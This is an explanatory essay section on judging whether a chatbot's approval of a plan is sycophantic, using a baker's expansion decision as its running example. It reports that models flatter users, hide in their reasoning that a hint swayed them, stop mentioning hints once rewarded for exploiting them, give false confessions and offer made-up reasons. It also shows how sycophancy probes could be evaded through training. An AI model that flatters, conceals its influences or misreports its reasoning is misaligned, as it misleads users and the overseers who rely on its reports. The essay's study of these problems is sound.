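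## Can stated confidence, track records or second opinions replace the missing cues?

The reversal test leaves all the work to the baker. She would have less to do if approval came with something that a person who praises every plan would struggle to supply, such as a financial stake or a track record. If the merchant offers to supply the second shop on credit until it covers its costs, he will lose money if it fails, so he has good reason not to make the offer to somebody with a bad plan. If he has praised twenty plans and she knows how those shops did, she can compare his praise with the results.

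A chatbot can't offer credit and loses nothing if the shop fails. Its developer might lose a customer, but one bakery is too small to influence how the developer trains the model. So the baker mostly has to rely on things she can check.

### Why free praise is weak evidence

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender can send it without any direct loss and the listener can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a well-informed sender who gives such a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. When each responds to the other as well as possible, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The messages are more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

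Full honesty is possible if both parties want exactly the same thing. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that messages carry no information when one party's gain is always the other's loss. The merchant fits neither case, because he wants the baker to expand whether or not her plan is good. If she treated the word "sound" as strong evidence, he would use it for every plan, and it would stop being evidence. Training that rewards users' approval can put a chatbot in the same position, even if the chatbot isn't scheming.

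In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that even a sender who doesn't care about the truth can make credible comparisons, because exaggerating the merits of one option means playing down another. If the merchant would sell as much flour to a shop by the station as to one by the school, he has no reason to lie about which site is better.

The baker could likewise give a chatbot two plans, without revealing which is hers, and ask which is more likely to cover its costs. A ranking doesn't show that either plan is good. But if she knows that the other plan came from a shop that barely covered its costs in its first year, a higher ranking for hers would help answer her question.

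### Confidence that can backfire

A speaker who says "I'm certain" has more to lose if the listener discovers a mistake than one who says "I think so". Stated confidence can therefore be informative, even though the two phrases are equally easy to say.

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested how confidence and mistakes affect a witness's credibility in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In one experiment, described in Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students read a court transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt. But if the transcript showed that the witness had got a time wrong by an hour and a half, they found the sure witness less credible. In the other experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident and at first preferred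 the confident witness. They switched to the hesitant one after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about something else that day.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) studied what happens when mistakes are harder to discover. They asked people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, with prizes for accuracy. A fictional adviser then suggested a weight and said how sure he was, and people could revise their estimates. In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. They rated confident advisers as more credible than unsure ones when the advisers were accurate (an average of 4.00 versus 3.67 out of 5), but less credible when they were inaccurate (2.23 versus 2.84).

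In the second study, 377 people received this feedback free, could buy it or got none. People without feedback rated accurate and inaccurate advisers as equally accurate. On average, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate but only 60% of the way towards an unsure one's. When feedback cost a lottery ticket, people bought it only 22% of the time. Confidence also discouraged people from checking whether their adviser was accurate. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one.

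### Does a chatbot sound as sure as it should?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. Their participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was correct. The researchers also calculated the model's own confidence from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, a figure chatbots don't usually show users.

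The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%, but people's estimates scored only 59% to 60%. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for signs of lying, someone sorting answers into right and wrong would be correct about 57% of the time from reading the explanations and about 70% of the time from the model's own confidence.

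Reading the explanation can help the baker more than judging sincerity, because it bears on whether the verdict is right. If she could tell sound verdicts from mistaken ones 57% of the time, an approval that seemed right to her would raise her confidence from 72.5% to 78%. At 70% accuracy, a confident approval would raise it to 86% and a hesitant one would lower it to 53%, a difference that could decide whether she signs the lease. But these rates come from exam and trivia questions, where nobody told the models which answer they hoped to hear. A model that repeats her opinion of the shop might also match her level of confidence.

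People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a further experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

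People's own answers did not become more accurate, because most people knew too little to improve on the model's. They chose the same answer as the model in 82% of cases. The lack of improvement matters less to the baker, who doesn't need to correct the chatbot's forecast as long as she knows when not to sign.

A chatbot's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless to a user. A chatbot that is right about 70% of plans and says "70% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell its good verdicts from its bad ones by that figure. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that research has concentrated on calibration and neglected the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It treats about 85% as the ceiling for this ability on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used. A signal at that ceiling would sort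 answers correctly about 77% of the time.

### What a published record would tell her

So far, the baker has had to guess how likely her source is to be indiscriminate, and that guess can change her confidence after an approval by about 20 points. A developer could give her better evidence by publishing how often its model agrees with users who are wrong. The table shows what she could conclude from that rate, starting from 60% confidence.

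| Agrees with users who are wrong | Confidence if it agrees with all users who are right | Confidence if it agrees with 70% of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 88% | 84% |
| 40% | 79% | 72% |
| 60% | 71% | 64% |
| 85% | 64% | 55% |

Even if a model approved every good plan, it would have to approve fewer than 37.5% of bad ones for a single approval to raise her confidence to the 80% she needs. The last column shows why she also needs to know how often the model approves when users are right. In the bottom row of that column, approval should make her slightly less confident in her plan.

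Some published figures look like this but can't fill the table. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, for example, reports agreement rates on questions with no agreed answer. The study also gave models pairs of stories describing the same quarrel from opposite sides, and measured how often the models cleared both tellers of blame. A developer could publish that rate as a ready-made reversal test. In either case, the baker would need to know that the figure covers subjects like hers and the version of the model she is using.

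### Do people use a record when they have one?

When people can't see an adviser's track record, they tend to judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict whether speed-daters would want to meet again. A computer model also gave a prediction each time. For the first 20 couples, the researchers chose cases where most people felt sure of their answer, and made the model agree with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. All three versions were right 70% of the time, but participants weren't told whether the predictions were correct.

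All the versions then gave identical advice on ten harder cases. People followed it more often if the model had agreed with them earlier, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. They also thought the model was more accurate if it had agreed with them. An adviser that only repeated people's opinions would have done very well if judged this way.

In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. People followed the model more when its accuracy was 80%, and how often they had agreed with it earlier no longer reliably affected how much they followed it. Among those who learned that the model was 80% accurate, people who had agreed with it more still rated it as more competent, but they did not follow it more.

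These models gave only predictions, whereas a chatbot can also argue for an answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of track records in conversation. People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with each person in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so how often it agreed did not indicate how accurate it was. In the fifth, it argued against an answer the person had been unsure about.

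In the first experiment, 123 people learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded 95% of people, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. Seeing four failures had made people more careful, but most still gave in on a question they were unsure about. They also could not tell why the chatbot kept failing, and thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

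Across all the experiments, people who got feedback followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. People who got no feedback followed the reliable one 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the two were about equally persuasive. Trust started high instead of building gradually, and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with winning people over, though this doesn't prove that flattery persuaded them.

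The baker won't get feedback on her own plan until she has paid rent for a year, but she can build a small track record for the chatbot from plans whose results she already knows. Suppose she knows of a café that closed within a year because its costs were too high. She describes its plan to the chatbot as hopefully as she would her own, without saying that the café closed. The discriminating source rejects 80% of bad plans, compared with 15% for the indiscriminate source.

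| Result of her check | Chance that the source is discriminating | Confidence if it then approves her plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 50% | 73% |
| Praises the failed plan | 19% | 66% |
| Rejects the failed plan | 84% | 82% |
| Rejects two failed plans | 97% | 86% |

If the chatbot judges bakeries as well as it judges cafés, one rejection would be enough for her to sign after an approval. She should avoid famous failures, which may be in its training data, and good plans that failed through bad luck. She should also include a plan that succeeded, to check that the chatbot doesn't reject every plan, the café included.

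### A second opinion from another model

One approval from a discriminating source would raise the baker's confidence in the plan to 87%, and a second, independent one would raise it to 97%. Two independent approvals from indiscriminate sources would raise it only to 65%. So asking a second chatbot doesn't solve the problem of sycophancy if that chatbot is sycophantic too.

Nor are chatbots independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and found that the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If several forecasters make errors of similar size, and r is the correlation between any two of them, averaging n forecasts is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

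equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

Choosing better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or underlying design. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. Those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A user who doesn't know which model is best might still gain something from a vote, but chatbots that all agree can easily be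 wrong.

Suppose a second discriminating source repeats 95% of the first one's correct approvals and 70% of its mistaken ones. Its approval would raise the baker's confidence only from 87% to 90%, but its rejection would lower her confidence to 53%. When errors overlap this much, she should ask a second model mainly to see whether it objects.

The baker's own opinion can also make two advisers agree. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a charitable donation with a person or a language model, and both recommended giving about the same amount. The human advisers resembled the people they advised because they came from the same population, while the model came to resemble them by accommodating their views. If the baker tells two chatbots that she expects the shop to succeed, they may agree because both are repeating her opinion, so she should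 leave it out of both questions.

A person with different information is a better second source. An accountant who has seen the books of other local bakeries may catch a mistake that every chatbot makes. But the accountant should form a view before hearing the chatbot's answer, or the two opinions won't be independent.

### What people do with several opinions

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AI models about strangers' incomes, defendants' chances of reoffending and the outcomes of speed dates. Each model was right 70% of the time, and the researchers chose models that often disagreed. Advice from three models improved people's accuracy on two of the three tasks, for example from 70.6% to 73.7% for incomes, but advice from five gave no further benefit.

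When all three models opposed a person's correct answer about an income, the person kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one of the three dissented. Dissent seems to help people resist wrong advice, but they also need to follow correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that researchers need to measure both. The table shows both for people whose first answer differed from the majority of the panel.

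| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Two to one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Two to one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Two to one | 37% | 35% |

When a model dissented, people followed the majority less often, and the drop was about the same whether the majority was right or wrong. The two rates are close in every row. People became more cautious but not much better at recognizing bad advice. Some of that caution was reasonable, because a split panel is weaker evidence than a unanimous one, especially when the models' errors differ as much as they did here.

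### Warnings

A warning is the simplest notice a developer can add. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk with a chatbot instructed to take their side about a real personal conflict. One group saw no label, another saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw a banner that added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group also read that this can harm relationships and well-being.

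Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small (0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations). Neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People still felt just as understood and validated, and those feelings may be how the chatbot influenced them.

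The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered some measures of trust by 0.11 standard deviations, a statistically significant effect. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by almost as much (0.08 and 0.09), but those effects were not significant. The margins of error allow for a reduction of up to 0.20 in that belief, so the warnings may have a small benefit.

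The experiment also had no chatbot that judged conflicts fairly, so it can't show whether the warnings helped people recognize sycophancy or would have lowered their trust in a good adviser just as much.

General distrust leads to worse decisions when the advice is mostly good. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers varied how finely the AI divided its advice and whether it gave explanations, which affected how often people followed the advice but not how well they told correct advice from flawed advice. People who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

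### Notices about a particular reply

A notice is more useful if it appears only with some replies. Sun and Wang propose that chatbots signal when they adapt to the user, according to the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026). They have not tested such a signal. The software could, for example, answer each question twice, once without the user's opinion, and notify the user if the verdict changed.

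Suppose this notice appeared with 60% of the indiscriminate source's approvals and 10% of the discriminating source's. An approval with the notice would leave the baker 65% sure of her plan, and one without it 77% sure. Even 77% is short of 80%, but the 12-point gap is bigger than the one she could get from the merchant's face. The developer would have to be willing to show a message that makes its product look less trustworthy.

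Cited sources give the baker something to check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which a sender can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A chatbot that links to a current listing for her street comes closer to disclosure, because she can compare the listed rent with her own figure. It can still mislead her by citing three bakeries that thrived and leaving out six that closed. She can ask it for the closures, or look them up herself.

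The links help only if she opens them. In the weight-guessing study, people with a confident adviser were the least likely to pay for a check. A long list of sources might likewise make a reply seem so well supported that she doesn't open any of them.

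## Can a model's reasoning or internal activity show why it agreed?

Developers can partly look inside a chatbot to see why it praised a plan, but nobody can look inside the flour merchant's head. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can save this text along with the numbers the model computed while producing the answer. If either record showed that the baker's own opinion had produced the verdict, the developer could tell her so.

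### What the reasoning admits

Researchers usually test displayed reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again and suggest a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning cites the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 reasoning models that anyone can download acknowledge hints that change their answers. One hint stated that a Stanford professor believed the wrong answer. It changed the models' answers in 2,034 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence in 53.9% of them. The experiment extends one by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 across several kinds of hint. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because the new hints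 were more explicit or the judging was more lenient.

The percentage depends heavily on how the reasoning is judged. The 53.9% comes from a model that decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A looser method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", gave 97.3%. So the reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but made clear only about half the time that the professor's opinion had determined the answer. A user who skims such reasoning may see the opinion mentioned briefly, then a page of argument that seems to reach the same answer without it.

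*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) used a hint closer to the baker's situation: "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B." The models chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint in 45.5% of trials and mentioned the hint in 43.6%. Both percentages cover all trials, so they don't show how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it.

Many users never see the reasoning. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it in about 87.5% of cases but the reply in only 28.6%, by a rough keyword count across all of Young's hints. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Developers of closed models often keep the full reasoning private, so *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied only open models.

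### Why silence can reassure too much

Suppose the indiscriminate source always bases its approval on the baker's opinion and its reasoning mentions this 54% of the time, while the discriminating source's reasoning never mentions such an influence. If the baker reads the reasoning and finds no mention of it, her confidence in the plan should rise from 72.5% to 77%. If she took this as proof that the source was discriminating, her confidence would rise to 87% and she would sign the lease. The indiscriminate source's reasoning would have to mention the influence at least 72% of the time before finding no mention justified the 80% confidence she needs to sign.

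Reasoning does make models less sycophantic in most cases. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared six older models with and without it. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned a right answer for the user's wrong one 38% of the time; with reasoning, it did so 8% of the time. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet went the other way, from 8% to 17%.)

Where sycophancy persisted, it was often hard to see in the reasoning. On questions with a right answer, the most common pattern was to argue for one answer, or none, and then switch abruptly to the user's, which the baker could notice. On matters of judgement, the reasoning typically gave only the advantages of the user's choice, and a one-sided case for a second shop looks much like a favourable review. Reasoning influenced by a suggestion hardly differed in length, sentence structure or tone from reasoning written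 without one. The reasoning also usually left out the suggestion when models started to lean towards it but recovered, so this omission is common whether or not the model gave in.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and labelled their reasoning and final answers separately as sycophantic or not. The two labels nearly always matched, with an average gap of 1.39% in single exchanges and 0.77% when the user kept pushing. The reasoning rarely contained a franker opinion than the reply, so there was very little leakage in Ekman and Friesen's terms.

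*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to using admissions as the test of honest reasoning, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For example, the baker's optimism might lead a model to look for points in the plan's favour, find a good one and base its verdict on that. The reasoning would then be accurate but incomplete, and she still couldn't treat the verdict as independent of her opinion, since her opinion decided what the model looked for.

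Training could make a model's reasoning even less likely to reveal why it agreed. Chen and colleagues found that when training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. If a developer penalized reasoning that showed deference to the user, the model might defer as much as before but leave the deference out of its reasoning.

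### How a probe works

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises layer by layer. A probe is a simple formula that predicts some property of a reply from these numbers. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* builds its probes as follows:

1. Collect replies that agree with a user's false claim, replies that agree with a true claim, and replies that disagree. Keep only questions that the model reliably gets right when nobody suggests an answer, so that ignorance doesn't pass for sycophancy.
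2. Run each reply through the model and record the activations at its end, in one layer.
3. Average the activations of the sycophantic agreements and subtract the average for all the other replies. The result is called a direction.
4. To score a new reply, multiply each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and add up the products.

If the lists had only two numbers, the sycophantic average might be (3, 1) and the other average (1, 2), so the direction would be (2, −1). A new reply with activations (2.5, 1) would score 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The sycophantic average scores 5 and the other average scores 0. The reply's score is closer to 5, so the probe would flag it as sycophantic.

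In the early layers of the models tested, such probes could distinguish agreement from disagreement, but not sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. In later layers, they distinguished the two kinds of agreement well. In late layers of Llama 3.3 70B, for example, they correctly classified 92.5% of sycophantic agreements and 94.2% of genuine ones.

Praise had its own direction, nearly unrelated to either kind of agreement. The researchers also added these directions to a model's activations while it answered. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 17 percentage points on average, and changed the rate of every other behaviour by no more than about one point.

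If a probe worked as well on business plans, it would outperform every other cue the baker has considered. She would be 97% sure of her plan if the probe didn't flag the model's approval, and 14% sure if it did.

But this probe's task was easy. The model almost never agreed with false claims about such simple sums and facts, so the researchers probably had to supply the sycophantic replies themselves. The labels also coincided with whether the user's claim was true, so the probe may have detected the model's knowledge that a statement was false rather than a tendency to please. Detecting that knowledge would help the baker only if the model knew whether her shop would succeed, which it doesn't.

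For harder questions, the same paper reports tests of changing the model's behaviour, not detecting it, and the effects were smaller. Subtracting the sycophantic direction reduced agreement with misinformation from 49.8% to 45.3%.

### Do probes work on new material?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used cases where the model actually gave in to the user. They asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user whose biography claimed expertise and who named an answer. In the sycophantic examples, the model dropped its original answer for the user's. The comparison examples used the same questions and biographies, but the user named a different answer and the model kept its original one.

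A probe trained on such examples of sycophancy did very well on others like them. Probes trained on other kinds of true and false statements, such as facts about the world or about novels, worked well on each other's statements but did little better than chance on sycophancy. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on all of them, so a developer apparently needs examples of sycophancy to detect it.

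The table shows what these results would mean for the baker if a probe flagged mistaken approvals of her plan as accurately as it flagged the sycophantic answers in the tests. The accuracy rates are calculated from Ying and colleagues' scores, using the same bell-curve assumption as before.

| Probe | Accuracy | Confidence if not flagged | Confidence if flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on sycophancy, tested on similar cases | 88% | 95% | 26% |
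| Trained on other true and false statements | 54% | 76% | 69% |

The second probe is about as accurate as people are at judging strangers. Its accuracy seems to be limited partly by the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant. Probes built on other statements scored 0.74 at detecting sycophancy in Llama 70B before that training and 0.62 after it, where 0.5 is chance.

Sycophancy also varies from one setting to another. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes on five sets of sycophantic replies and tested each probe on the other sets. The sets fell into two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between them. Transfer improved when the researchers had the model play characters such as a yes-man, a flatterer and a blunt adviser, and looked for sycophancy only along the main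 differences between those characters' activations. Their models were small, and each test set had only 22 to 40 examples. Even so, a developer who trained a probe on trivia would be unwise to assume it worked on bakery plans.

Probes also sometimes reveal little that the text doesn't. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes to recognize the point in a model's reasoning where it drifts towards the user's suggestion. In two Qwen models, the probes were about as accurate as a classifier that read only the words. When the drift was strong, the probes were three to five percentage points more accurate.

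Feng and colleagues tracked three models' leanings during reasoning and found that some began with their unbiased answer, then shifted towards the user's. A probe applied only at the start would miss this shift.

### Who would see the warning?

The baker can't read a commercial chatbot's activations, so the developer would have to run the probe and show her the result. Whether she should heed a warning would depend on how common sycophancy was. If 50 of 1,000 approvals were sycophantic, a probe with the accuracy reported for Llama 3.3 70B would flag about 46 of them, along with about 55 of the 950 genuine approvals. More than half of its warnings would be wrong, and users might learn to ignore them. In the running example, where 27% of approvals are mistaken, 86% of the warnings would be right.

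A probe like the one trained on real switches indicates, in effect, whether the model would have answered differently if the user hadn't given an opinion. The baker can test that herself by asking again in a new conversation and leaving out her opinion. But the probe would check every reply, including the ones she never thought to question.

Developers might also train the model to score lower on the probe. Papadatos and Freedman reported in 2024 that penalizing a model according to a probe's score reduced its sycophancy. But a model could lower its score either by agreeing less with people who are wrong or by representing the same agreement in a form the probe doesn't recognize. After enough such training, a low score would be weaker evidence than before. A developer who wanted to show users the score would do better to keep that probe out of training.

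### Asking the chatbot afterwards

The baker could ask the chatbot whether it agreed to please her. Mehta tried something similar with 11 models, asking after each answer whether the model had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. Under ordinary instructions, the models had mentioned the hint in 20.7% of their answers, but when asked, they confirmed noticing it 99.4% of the time.

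The baker already knows that the chatbot noticed her opinion. She wants to know whether her opinion swayed it, and the results on this are confusing. Mehta counts 382 trials in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it. The model "denied in probe" in 317 of them and admitted in 65. That is far too many denials to fit the 99.4% if the models were denying that they noticed the hint. If they were denying that it influenced them, they admitted its influence only 17% of the time.

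Models also make false confessions. When told in advance to look for hints and report them, they reported one in 68.2% of trials that contained none. They reported one in 88.6% of trials that contained the hint about the user's belief, which is only 1.3 times as often. If the baker's question worked the same way on the two kinds of source, a confession would lower her confidence from 72.5% to 71%. An agreeable chatbot may confess because her question suggests that she expects it to.

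The reasons a chatbot gives may also be wrong. Hao and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models, such as one saying that Einstein should be left off a list of great scientists because pseudoscientists had misused his name. The models usually complied. When asked why Einstein was missing, they gave the inserted reason between 14% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, but only between 1% and 18% of the time when that reason was hatred of humans. Otherwise they gave a respectable but unrelated reason, such as a wish to cover different fields. These rates may be a little low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the list still included the expected name. The experiment wasn't about sycophancy, but it is a reason to doubt a chatbot's sensible-sounding explanation of why it liked the plan.

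Special training may improve such reports. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can follow its answer with a confession, which lists what the answer should have done and where it fell short. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, so the model was not penalised for admitting a fault. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess an average of 4.4% of the time.

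That figure is a share of all the tests, not of the violations. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of the tests, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. The tests covered faults such as cheating and hallucination, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for sycophancy. The model also confessed in response to a system message, which developers normally control, so the baker would again depend on the company to offer confessions.

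OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognized its mistake. Chatbots may often fail to recognize their sycophancy too. A chatbot that has adopted the baker's view, as an impressionable friend might, can honestly report that it judged the plan on its merits.
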